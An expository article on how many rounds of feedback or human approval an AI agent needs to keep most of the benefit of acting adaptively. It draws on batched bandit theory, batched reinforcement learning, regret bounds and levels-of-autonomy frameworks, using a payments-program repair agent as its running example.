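# How much autonomy an AI system needs to capture most of the benefit of agency

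## Agency as acting on feedback, and how to count rounds

An AI agent is a system that acts, observes the results, and chooses its next actions accordingly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents built on large language models as running a loop of planning, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. Autonomy is the extent to which the system runs the loop without a person taking part. A developer can let an agent repeat the loop thousands of times unattended, or make it stop for permission before each change of course. How much requiring permission reduces the benefit of agency depends on how many changes of course the task needs, so the first step is to count them.

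Suppose an agent has to repair a payments program that crashes on some orders. It can read the code, edit it and run the tests, and it has a budget of 200 steps. In the most rigid arrangement, the agent reads the bug report, writes a complete list of edits and commands, and carries out the whole list even if the third edit breaks something. In a second arrangement, the agent submits a plan, carries it out once a developer agrees, and comes back with the test results and a new plan, for four plans in all. In a third, the agent reads each test result as it arrives and decides what to do next without consulting the developer.

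Adaptivity means choosing later actions based on the results of earlier ones. The horizon, T, is the total number of steps, here 200. A round, or batch, is a block of actions that the agent chooses before using any of their results, and M is the number of rounds. M is 1 for the complete list, 4 for the approved plans and 200 for the agent working alone, which is full adaptivity (M = T). *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) uses the same definition for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The player commits to a list of choices, sees the rewards only after playing the whole list, and then draws up the next one. The player may set the lengths of the lists at the start or let them depend on earlier results. Similarly, the developer can schedule a meeting every 50 steps or ask the agent at each meeting how long it needs until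 the next.

Control engineers call a system open loop if it follows a complete list of steps fixed in advance, and closed loop if it chooses each step using feedback from earlier ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies these terms to language models and gives HuggingGPT as an example of an open-loop system, in which every action depends only on the initial observation. HuggingGPT plans its whole sequence of tasks from the user's request. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) gives ReAct and Reflexion as examples of feedback-based planning. Both mix planning with execution, so the agent can drop an infeasible step or correct a wrong assumption partway through.

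Feedback helps only under uncertainty. In deterministic problems, open loop is as good as closed loop, as the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) point out. An agent that knew exactly what each edit would do could write the entire repair at the start. The slides illustrate the value of feedback under uncertainty with a two-game chess match. Suppose that timid play draws 90% of games and loses the rest, that bold play wins 45% and loses the rest, and that a deciding game settles a tied match. Playing bold throughout wins 42.5% of matches, and no other fixed sequence of styles does better. Playing timid when ahead and bold otherwise wins 53.7%, which makes the weaker player the favourite.

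That rule is a policy, meaning it specifies what to do in each situation. The player can write it down before the match and never revise it, and their choices will still respond to the score. So a person could approve the policy once, in advance, without losing anything. Much of the case for limited autonomy depends on this possibility.

Two further terms measure how well a system learns over many trials. Suppose the agent repairs faults all year and has several repair strategies to choose from. Regret is the reward lost, over all steps, compared with always taking the best option. If the best strategy repairs nine faults in ten, and the agent spends 100 faults on one that repairs six in ten, its regret is 30 repairs. Minimax regret is the smallest regret an algorithm can guarantee on the worst problem of a class. Sample complexity is the number of trials needed to find a near-optimal answer.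 Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, write the two as follows, with v* for the value of the best policy, v(t) for the value of the policy in use at trial t, and v̂ for the value of the policy the learner finally recommends:

regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of (v* − v(t))

sample complexity = the T needed to ensure that v* − v̂ ≤ ε

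Regret measures the total loss from the mistakes an agent makes while learning. Sample complexity counts only the number of trials, so it suits an agent practising on a copy of the program, where a failed repair harms nobody. Regret is the better measure on the live payments system.

### The retained share

The benefit of adaptivity is the difference between what a fully adaptive system achieves and what the same system achieves in one round. The retained share is the part of that difference which M rounds keep. Writing V(M) for the value achieved with M rounds,

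retained share = (V(M) − V(1)) / (V(T) − V(1)).

Suppose that, out of 1,000 faults, the agent repairs 400 from complete lists, 940 with four approved plans and 990 on its own. The retained share is 540/590, or about 92%, but the agent leaves 60 faults unrepaired with approved plans, six times as many as the 10 it leaves on its own. Which comparison matters depends on how serious an unrepaired fault is.

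The gap can be wider still in bandit problems. With two options, T = 1,000,000 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a player who gets no feedback can lose around half a million in the worst case. A player with two rounds, one to test the options and one to exploit the apparent winner, can hold the loss to the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000. Full adaptivity brings it to the order of √T, or 1,000. If these were the actual losses, the two-round player would keep about 98% of the benefit of adaptivity but have ten times the regret of the fully adaptive player. This arithmetic is only illustrative, since it ignores constant factors and the worst problem for one player is not the worst for another. Removing the remaining factor of ten takes few additional rounds. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) put the number of rounds needed for the optimal order of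 regret at about log log T, which grows extremely slowly with T.

The share is undefined when feedback has no value, as in a deterministic problem, because the denominator is zero. When feedback is worth very little, a share of 50% may mean only a trivial loss. The measured share can also exceed one, because a developer who spots a mistake while approving a plan adds value unrelated to the number of rounds. Excluding that value would require a reviewer who approves everything, which is unrealistic because people want reviewers to catch mistakes.

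### Observations, policy changes and approvals

Saying that the agent with four approved plans has M = 4 assumes that it ignores test results while carrying out each plan. But a plan can include the instruction "if a test fails, undo the last edit and try the next candidate", which makes the plan a policy. The agent may then read 200 test results, change its policy three times and ask for approval four times. Anyone who wants to limit the agent has to decide whether to limit its observations of the environment, its changes of policy or the human approvals.

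One robot experiment distinguishes receiving new observations from changing the policy. In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text) controlled a simulated robot arm by writing a short Python function. The function responded to new readings at each of 500 steps, but its logic stayed fixed for 50 steps at a time. The model then looked at new camera images and rewrote the function, about ten times per episode. This system succeeded 35.1% of the time on 57 tasks. When the model wrote the function only once, the success rate was 3.5%, even though the function still reacted at every step.

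Reacting was not enough because the error was often in the code. If the function closes the gripper at the wrong moment, new readings will not fix its logic. After a rewrite, the arm went back and lifted the object in 27.3% of failed grasps. The evidence is limited to one episode per task in each condition, and writing ten short functions may simply be easier than writing a single function for the whole task. Naouali and colleagues tested only an interval of 50 steps, so a retained share can't be calculated from their results. Ten policy versions outperformed one by a factor of ten, but it is unknown whether 500 would do better still.

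*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A thermostat reacts to temperature but does not adapt in this way. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still follows the same rule, so it is not an agent. A policy that is frozen after training is generally not an agent either. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. In the payments program, the agent in this sense is the approved policy plus whatever rewrites it, and M counts how often the rewriting can take effect.

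In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn policies from rewards, Yin and colleagues distinguish two limits on how often a learner changes its policy. With low switching cost, the learner may change its policy only a limited number of times. With low batch complexity, it must also schedule its batches ahead of time and look at the data only when a batch is complete. The batch limit is stricter, because a learner with only a switching limit can watch every result and save its changes for when the evidence calls for one. The developer's agent could ask for a meeting when the tests turn up something unexpected if it had only a switching limit, but under a batch limit it would report on a fixed schedule, such as every Friday.

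In some settings, each policy change needs its own approval. Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, give the example of medical treatment, where experts approve a fixed policy, the policy runs to collect data, and the experts must approve any new policy before it replaces the old one. They measure switching in two ways. Global switching cost counts how many times the policy changes at all, and local switching cost counts the combinations of step and situation in which the prescribed action changes. Similarly, for a developer, approving a one-line amendment to a plan is much less work than approving a new plan, although both count as one policy change.

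In other cases, the number of approvals differs from the number of times the agent changes its plan or policy. An approval regime is a rule that says which actions, plans or policies a person must approve, and when. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues discuss regimes in which the user authorises individual high-stakes actions, such as a large financial transaction. A user may give a hundred such approvals without any change in the agent's policy. They also suggest that agents could "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them, so that approvals depend on how much time has passed. A developer can also approve the goal of the repair once and let the agent replan any number of times. All of these regimes are fairly easy to change without retraining the model, because approval checkpoints can sit in what Reid and colleagues call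 the harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions.

A language model with frozen weights is, strictly speaking, a single policy that maps everything in its context, including its own earlier plans and the latest test results, to a next action. On that description, even the fully autonomous repair involves no policy change, and a developer could "approve the policy" by approving the model while knowing almost nothing about which edits to expect. Counting policy changes is useful for oversight only if the approver can read and check the policy, as with a written plan that spells out its conditions or a short control function like the robot's. The number of policy changes in an agent's work therefore depends partly on where one draws the line between the policy and whatever revises it.

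### Five roles for the person

The best-known vocabulary for degrees of autonomy comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five levels after the role left to the user. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without involving the user. Autonomy in this sense is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In the table below, the first two columns and the examples follow the paper, which classified the products as of June 2025. The column on rounds applies the definitions given above.

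| Role of the user | What the user does | Example | What limits the number of rounds, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work, calls on the agent for subtasks, invokes or approves its actions | Microsoft Copilot | The user's own pace; M can be close to T |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, edits the agent's work, can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator | Very little; both sides adjust continually |
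| Consultant | Gives feedback on the plan, supplies expertise and preferences, requests changes | Gemini Deep Research | The number of consultations, if the agent may replan only then |
| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves blockers | Devin | Nothing, unless a change of plan itself requires approval |
| Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off switch | Voyager | Nothing; M = T |

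The number of rounds does not rise steadily from the top of this table to the bottom. An operator who looks at every test result before telling the agent what to do next is running a slow closed loop with a human in it, and M is near T. The consultant's role comes closest to a small M, because the agent does most of the planning and execution and the person mainly reviews the plan. But Feng and colleagues do not forbid the agent from changing its plan between consultations, so keeping M small requires an added rule.

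On the standard description of the approver's role, the agent turns to the user for credentials, consequential actions and obstacles it cannot overcome, and may change its plan any number of times in between. This is not batch approval, because approvals are few but M is unlimited. However, Feng and colleagues also let the user specify beforehand which conditions require approval. If the user specifies "any change to the plan", the role becomes the arrangement with four approved plans. How carefully people read such requests is a separate, empirical question.

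Feng and colleagues also propose a test for an agent's level. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until the agent passes a chosen threshold of success. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to be competent. To measure the retained share, an evaluator works in the opposite direction, starting with an agent that can do the job alone and restricting its changes of course until it performs noticeably worse.

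Neither number captures everything people mean by agency. Feng and colleagues distinguish agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Some definitions also include goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, and its conditions for "functional agency" include generating actions toward an objective and representing how actions relate to outcomes. Shavit and colleagues divide "agenticness" into the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can handle, its adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and how far it can act without supervision.

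Round counts are relevant only to the last two of these. An agent that can revise its plan only four times, but chooses its own objectives and can move money, could be far more dangerous than one that revises its plan at every step inside a test environment. Measuring the value of extra rounds therefore requires holding the goal and the tools constant. Naouali and colleagues did this when they compared one control function with ten, using the same tasks, model and robot interface.

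## Learning the best option in a few batches

The K-armed bandit is the simplest setting for measuring how much extra rounds help. It is the bandit problem described earlier, with K options, called arms, whose unknown average rewards stay the same. For the payments program, the arms are K repair strategies and each step is a fault, with a reward of 1 if the repair succeeds and 0 if it fails. The goal and the options never change, so if two players differ only in when they see their results, any difference in their losses comes from adaptivity.

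An option's gap, Δ, is how far its average reward falls below that of the best option. Regret is the sum over all options of each option's gap times the number of times the player uses it. In the batched version, the M batches end at times t(1), t(2), …, t(M) = T. *Batched bandit problems*, motivated mainly by clinical trials, shows how regret depends on M for two options. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* extends the analysis to K options.

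### Successive elimination

The algorithm for K options is a batched form of successive elimination, and it works as follows.

1. Mark all K options as active.
2. Use every active option the same number of times until the batch ends.
3. Compute the average reward of each active option over all its uses so far. Drop every option whose average is below the highest by at least √(γ log(TK)/τ), where τ is the number of uses per option so far and γ is a constant of at least 12.
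4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a longer batch.
5. In the last batch, use only the active option with the highest average.

The margin in step 3 allows for luck. An average over τ random rewards typically misses the true value by about 1/√τ, so the margin shrinks as the player tries each option more often. With four strategies and a million faults, it is 0.43 after 1,000 uses of each strategy and 0.14 after 10,000. These margins are cautious, partly because the formula is designed for noisier rewards than a simple success or failure. This caution keeps the probability that the algorithm drops the best option, or keeps a poor one after there is enough evidence to drop it, to at most 2/(TK). The player doesn't explore in the last batch because there are no later choices in which to use the results.

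Each batch is a plan that a person can read in one line, such as "use strategies A, B and D 400 times each, then report". Within a batch, the player can finish all the uses of one strategy before starting the next, which keeps the number of switches small. For two options, *Batched bandit problems* shows that about log log T switches are enough to achieve the optimal order of regret.

### Why each batch is longer than the last

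The algorithm still needs a schedule. The right one follows from a short calculation, shown here without K, constants and logarithms. After t steps, the player can detect a gap larger than about 1/√t. An option that is still active at time t(m−1) therefore has a gap of at most about 1/√(t(m−1)). The player cannot drop it before t(m), and by then the lost reward is at most t(m)/√(t(m−1)). In the first batch the player knows nothing, so the gap could be as large as 1 and the lost reward as large as t(1).

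The worst problem for a given schedule is the one whose gap makes the most expensive batch as expensive as possible. The best schedule therefore makes all batches equally expensive. Writing a for the common cost,

t(1) = a, and t(m) = a × √t(m−1) for every later batch.

Substituting each line into the next gives t(2) = a^(3/2), t(3) = a^(7/4) and in general t(m) = a^(2 − 2^(1−m)). The last batch has to end at T, so a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). This number is both the length of the first batch and the order of the regret. With K restored, and up to logarithmic factors,

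minimax regret = √K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

Later batches can be longer because every remaining option is nearly as good as the best one, so the player loses little by going a long time without feedback. Early on, a long batch could waste thousands of steps on a terrible option.

Equal batches do badly for the same reason. With a million steps, five equal batches and two options, the first batch lasts 200,000 steps. If one option is far worse than the other, the player loses about 100,000 before seeing any result. The loss from an obvious mistake is proportional to T/M, so adding a few more equal batches barely helps. For this problem, a developer should review the agent's repair strategies at short intervals at the start and long intervals later, rather than at regular ones.

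No algorithm can beat this rate. Suppose the gap between two options is about 1/√t(m−1). At time t(m−1) the player cannot reliably tell which option is better, so there is a substantial chance that it uses the worse one throughout the next batch. Under any schedule, at least one batch is long enough for the expected loss to be about a. *Batched bandit problems* proves this for two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* proves it for K options.

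The proof for K options also covers players who choose the length of each batch after seeing the results so far. The lower bound on regret is then smaller by a factor of M², and it is not known whether this reduction is real or only a weakness of the proof. The factor has a negligible effect on how regret grows with T, so by that measure, choosing the date of the next review at each review has essentially no advantage over setting all the dates at the start. With five batches, however, M² is 25, so the theorem does not rule out a practical benefit.

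### One million steps

The table applies the formula to T = 1,000,000, ignoring K, constants and logarithms. Value is the negative of regret, so the retained share for M rounds is (1,000,000 − regret)/(1,000,000 − 1,000).

| Rounds, M | Batches end at step | Worst-case regret | Retained share | Regret relative to full adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,000 times |
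| 2 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.1% | 10 times |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,700 | 99.8% | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 99.9% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 | 1,250 | 99.97% | 1.25 times |
| 1,000,000 | every step | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

The share for two rounds is slightly higher than the 98% calculated earlier because the formula uses T rather than half of T as the loss without feedback.

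A few rounds are enough because the gap from the optimal rate shrinks quickly with each one. The exponent 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)) equals 1/2 + 1/(2(2^M − 1)), so the rate with M rounds is the optimal √T times an extra factor of T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). The exponent of this factor is 1/2 for one round, and each additional round more than halves it, to 1/6, 1/14, 1/30 and 1/62. The factor becomes a constant once 2^M is about as large as log T, or M is about log log T. Squaring the horizon doubles log T, so going from a million steps to a trillion requires only one more round.

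These figures are worst-case rates, and no single problem produces all of them. The gap between options that causes the largest loss depends on the schedule. For a fully adaptive player it is around 0.001, which is barely detectable in a million steps, while for a player with no feedback it is 1. The differences among the lower rows are also too small for the theory to resolve. The guarantee in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* includes a factor of √log(KT), which is about 3.8 for two options and a million steps. That is larger than the whole difference between three rounds and full adaptivity. The formula supports the claim that two or three well-timed looks at the results remove almost all of the loss, but it cannot show that a fifth look is useful.

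In simulations with two options and a gap of 0.1, *Batched bandit problems* compared its five-batch schedule with UCB2, a standard algorithm that updates far more often. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the five-batch schedule had lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 batches. UCB2 did better in most other conditions, except when the rewards had heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values.

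Karpov and Zhang (2021) tested a different batched method in *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits*. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. The batched version computes these probabilities at the start of each batch and divides the batch among the options in proportion to them. On many of their datasets, a version with few batches had lower regret than fully adaptive Thompson sampling. More feedback cannot hurt a player who uses it perfectly, so such results reflect the imperfections of a particular adaptive algorithm. A real agent may also use feedback imperfectly, so its measured retained share could exceed one.

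These results all assume that each option's average reward stays constant. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* shows that if an adversary can choose the rewards, the number of batches needed grows as √(T/K).

### Easy problems need more rounds

A schedule can meet the worst-case standard and still perform poorly on an easy problem. Suppose the agent has two repair strategies with a gap of Δ = 0.5 and follows the five-batch schedule. It spends half of the first batch's 1,250 steps on the worse strategy, so it loses about 310 repairs even if it uses the better one from then on. A fully adaptive agent loses about (log T)/Δ, or 28 repairs. The batched agent loses eleven times as many, but its retained share is still 99.9% because an agent with no feedback would lose 250,000.

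Problem-dependent regret is the standard that penalises this. It compares the player, on each problem, with what full adaptivity would achieve on that same problem. To do well by this standard, the player needs a schedule in which each boundary is a constant multiple of the one before:

t(m) = b × t(m−1), with b = T^(1/M).

Detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² steps and adds about 1/Δ of regret. The player does not know Δ, so the next boundary may come up to b times too late, which raises the regret to as much as b/Δ. With K options and M rounds over T steps, the regret is about K × T^(1/M)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. At a million steps, the factor T^(1/M) is 1,000 for two rounds, 100 for three, 16 for five and 2 for twenty. Reducing it to a constant takes about log T rounds, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* proves that at least log T/log log T are necessary.

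The two standards differ because the minimax standard is based on the number of lost repairs, while the problem-dependent standard is based on ratios. Under the minimax standard, a loss of up to about √T is acceptable on any problem, so the player has no reason to look at the results before step 1,000. Under the problem-dependent standard, wasting a few hundred steps is a serious failure if the problem needed only thirty. The five-batch schedule that suits this standard has boundaries at 16, 251, 4,000, 63,000 and 1,000,000. The right standard depends on the work. An agent that makes one choice and applies it a million times can ignore a loss of 300, but an agent that faces thousands of small, easy choices would waste steps in a long first batch every time.

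If the player knew the gap, two batches would be enough under either standard. *Batched bandit problems* points out that the player could end the first batch at the time needed to detect that gap, then commit to the option that looks better. Batches beyond the second are therefore needed only because the player doesn't know the gap.

Choosing batch lengths based on earlier results can improve the problem-dependent guarantee. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, the algorithm uses each active option about b^m times in batch m, so a batch is shorter when fewer options are active. This replaces K/Δ in the bound with the sum of each inferior option's 1/Δ. The new bound is smaller by a factor of up to K when one option is nearly as good as the best and the rest are much worse. The algorithm eliminates those much worse options early, whereas a schedule fixed in advance would still reserve time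 for them.

### Finding the best option without counting losses

An agent practising on a copy of the payments program only needs to find the best strategy in as few trials as possible. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, studied this as a problem of finding the most biased of n coins, when the player knows a lower bound Δ on the gap between the best coin and the next. With r rounds, their algorithm needs a number of tosses of order

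(n/Δ²) × (log^(r)(n) + log(1/δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of error and log^(r) means taking the logarithm r times. For 65,536 coins and logarithms to base 2, the term log^(r)(n) is 16 with one round, 4 with two, 2 with three and 1 with four. Even a player with no feedback needs only a modest multiple of the optimal number of tosses.

Bringing this term down to a constant takes log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. It is 4 for 65,536 and at most 5 for any n that could occur in practice. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs about log* n rounds to do this.

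Earlier algorithms discarded half the coins in each round, so they needed about log n rounds, or 16 for 65,536 coins. The new algorithm discards an increasing fraction in each round. In the first round it tosses each coin only enough to get a rough estimate, and it keeps enough coins that some bad estimates do no harm. With fewer coins left, it can toss each one more times for the same total. This improves the estimates, so it can discard a far larger fraction in the next round.

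Five rounds are enough only because the player knows the gap in advance and accepts as many tosses as the worst case requires, where every inferior coin is nearly as good as the best. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its player does not know the gap and wants to spend few trials on clearly bad options. This takes about log(1/Δ) batches, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and the paper cites a nearly matching lower bound by Tao and colleagues. As with the geometric schedule, the player has to work down through the possible gaps, for instance by testing for 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. A gap of 0.01 would take about seven halvings.

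The number of batches falls again when the player demands near certainty. As δ approaches zero, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues achieves the optimal number of trials with three batches in expectation. It first estimates each option's average, then uses the estimates to calculate how many trials each option needs. Near certainty requires so many trials that the initial estimates add almost nothing to the total. This limit is only a rough guide for error probabilities that anyone would choose in practice.

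Earlier bounds on the number of trials and batches that elimination needs held only when the algorithm returned the best option. If it dropped the best option by accident, it could keep trying to tell the others apart, with no limit on trials or batches. Jin and colleagues' second algorithm checks whether the best option has been lost, and its bounds hold on average over all outcomes.

### Options that resemble one another

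So far, trying one option has revealed nothing about the others. In a linear bandit, each option has d known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Trying any option therefore gives information about the weights, and so about every option. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) shows that about log log T batches again suffice for the optimal worst-case regret. Up to logarithmic factors, this regret is now of order √(dT), so it depends on the number of features instead of the number of options.

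Asymptotic optimality requires regret to match log T times the best possible constant as T grows without limit. No algorithm restricted to one or two batches can achieve this, but three batches are enough. A short first batch gives rough estimates of the weights. The second uses those estimates to choose the trials that best separate the leading option from its rivals, and the third uses the winner. With only two batches, a player must either design the comparison without the rough estimates or commit to an option without making the comparison.

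This design matters when the most informative option is a bad one. Suppose two options are nearly tied and a third is obviously worse, but trying the third would reveal the weight that determines which of the two is better. Algorithms that try only options that might be the best soon stop trying the third, so they learn slowly. On test problems of this kind, Ren and colleagues found that their algorithm had about the same regret with three batches as the best sequential competitor had with more than 100,000. They ran each condition only ten times, on artificial problems with at most five features.

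In a kernelised bandit, the options are points in a continuous space, such as the settings of a machine, and the reward is an unknown smooth function of those points. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, determined how many batches this problem needs over T steps, including the constant in front of log log T. Their batch i has length T^(1 − a^i), where a sets how fast the batches grow. With a = 1/2, a million steps require five batches.

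Rougher functions need fewer batches. For a fairly rough function of five variables, a can be close to 1/4, which gives three batches at a million steps. Frequent feedback helps less here because such a function is hard to optimise even with full adaptivity. The optimal regret is about T^(3/4), or 32,000, so the player can make the first batch that long without changing the order of the total regret. Ma and colleagues also proved that choosing batch lengths during the process is essentially no better than fixing them in advance, as in the K-armed case.

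### The price of not knowing the difficulty

*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) directly measures how much worse a player does when it doesn't know how difficult the problem is. The player sees a description of the situation before each choice between two options, and the better option depends on the situation. For example, one repair strategy might be better for small faults and another for large ones. The problem is easier when the two options are rarely close to tied, because the player can then learn the right rule quickly. A number called the margin parameter describes how often near-ties occur.

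A player who knows the margin parameter can set the batch lengths to suit it. Jiang and Ma define regret inflation as the worst-case ratio between the regret of a player who does not know the parameter and the regret of one who does. If the player can adapt after every step, not knowing the parameter increases regret by at most logarithmic factors. With any fixed number of batches, regret inflation grows as a power of T, the number of steps. For situations described by a single number and reward functions of standard smoothness, their formula gives an exponent of 0.24 for two batches and at least 0.03 for five. Over a million steps, this makes regret about 28 times higher with two batches and at least about 1.5 times higher with five, before constants and logarithmic factors.

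The penalty disappears once the number of batches reaches the order of log log T, the same threshold as in the simpler problems. A developer who allows the agent only two reviews therefore needs to know in advance how hard the choice will be, but that knowledge helps much less with five or six reviews.

### Few batches with little memory

The results above assume that the player remembers everything from one batch to the next. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, limit the player to W bits of memory as well as a given number of batches. For near-optimal regret, a fully adaptive player needs only about log T bits, and a player with unlimited memory needs only about log log T batches. But a player under both limits needs at least about K/W batches. With 1,000 options and 20 bits, that is 50 batches, ignoring constants.

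The proof counts the information that must pass from one batch to the next. Suppose half of the K options have an average reward of 1/2 and the other half give no reward. To keep regret low, the player has to avoid the worthless options and test every good option thoroughly, because any good option might be slightly better than the rest. The player's behaviour must therefore reflect about K bits of information on which options are good. Results can influence later batches only through the W bits that the player can remember at each boundary, so B batches can carry at most about B × W bits. This gives B × W ≥ K, up to a constant.

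A player can come close to this limit by remembering the best option so far and comparing it with a small group of others at a time. More memory allows larger groups, so the player can test all K options in fewer batches. With enough memory to store an average for every option, the player can return to ordinary elimination.

The memory limit seldom matters for a computer program that can write its results to disk. It could matter for an agent that starts each round with only a short handover note. But even one page of text holds thousands of bits, so the K/W bound would require many extra rounds only if the options far outnumbered the bits in the note.

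The trade-off is harsher when the options are continuous. *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits* (Lyu and Huang, 2026) considers options that are points in a d-dimensional cube, where nearby points have similar rewards. Near-optimal regret over T steps requires the number of batches times the bits of memory to be at least T^(d/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With four dimensions and a million steps, the product is about 10,000, so a player with 20 bits of memory would need around 500 batches. With unlimited memory, about log log T batches would be enough.

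Lyu and Huang also found an exception to the rule that flexible batch lengths barely help. If a player has only one bit of memory and the batch boundaries are fixed in advance, regret is proportional to T at best, however many batches there are. The player can do much better by choosing the boundaries along the way, because the length of a batch can store information. The player makes the next batch longer or shorter depending on the outcome of a comparison, and later recovers that outcome from the step number at which a new batch begins.

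## Learning a policy when actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, choosing an option changes only the player's information. Most of an agent's actions also change the situation it faces next. For example, the agent repairing the payments program can test a patch only after writing it, and it cannot read a log file after deleting it.

The standard model of such tasks is the episodic Markov decision process. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as repairing one fault, and lasts H steps. At each step the agent is in one of S states, such as "fault reproduced, cause unknown", and picks one of A actions. The step, state and action determine the average reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of each possible next state. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start and has T steps in total, or N = T/H episodes, to learn them.

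A policy assigns an action to every combination of step and state, so it is a table with H × S entries. Regret is defined as before, with each episode counting as one trial.

An agent that acts for T = 1,000,000 steps in episodes of H = 20 steps has N = 50,000 episodes. If there are S = 100 states and A = 10 actions, a policy has 2,000 entries, one action for each state at each step, and there are 10^2000 possible policies. An agent could treat each policy as one option in a bandit problem, but *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) points out that both the regret and the number of policy changes would then grow with the number of policies. Practical methods have to use the overlap between policies, since running one policy gives information about every other policy that takes the same actions in the same states.

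### Why exploration takes several rounds

Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, and at each step one of ten possible actions makes progress while the other nine lead to a dead end. The agent can see when it has reached a dead end, but it earns a reward only for finishing the repair. It cannot learn anything about step 12 until it knows how to get through the first 11.

A fully adaptive agent tries the actions at each step one at a time. It needs at most nine failures to find the right one, so it fails in at most 180 of the 50,000 episodes. An agent with a single round has to choose its actions for all 50,000 episodes in advance. There are 10^20 possible sequences of actions, so it almost certainly fails in every episode.

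Between these extremes, the agent can learn several steps per round. To be sure of finding the next k correct actions in one round, it has to try all 10^k combinations, each in its own episode. It then needs one more round to use what it has learned. The table shows how many of the 50,000 episodes remain for successful repairs.

| Rounds of exploration | New steps learned per round | Episodes spent exploring | Episodes left for repairs | Retained share |
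|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 400,000 | none | about 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 50,000 | none | about 0% |
| 6 | 3 or 4 | 24,000 | 26,000 | 52% |
| 7 | 2 or 3 | 6,100 | 43,900 | 88% |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 49,800 | almost 100% |

In the two-option bandit with a million steps, two rounds were enough to get about 98% of the benefit of adaptivity. Here, an agent with five rounds of exploration gets none of that benefit, because it runs out of episodes before it reaches the reward. With a few more rounds, it gets nearly all of the benefit.

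With N episodes, one round can extend the known sequence by at most about log_A N steps, which is 4.7 in this example. The agent therefore needs at least H/log_A N rounds, or 4.3. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an algorithm whose regret grows only as √N needs at least about

H/log_A N + log log N

batches. The term log log N is the bandit rate, and the other term is the price of having to discover the situations one after another. More data reduces this price slowly. Getting from 4.3 rounds down to 2 would take ten billion episodes.

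*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same obstacle in realistic settings. Medical treatment often has several stages, and patients may drop out if one stage does not work, leaving researchers with too few patients to learn what works in the next. In the video game Breakout, a player who cannot yet keep the ball in play never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

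### Switches, batches and deployments

Researchers measure limited adaptivity in reinforcement learning by counting policy switches, batches or deployments, and the same algorithm can score very differently depending on which they count.

Limiting the number of policy switches lets the learner watch every result, while limiting the number of batches does not. A learner with few batches can still switch policies often, because one batch may contain many policies if the learner has listed them all beforehand.

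The number of deployments is a stricter measure than either. Each deployment runs one policy or one fixed mixture of policies, and all deployments have the same length. Huang and colleagues chose this definition for services such as recommendation systems and education software, where a new policy must pass internal tests before release but then quickly collects a lot of data.

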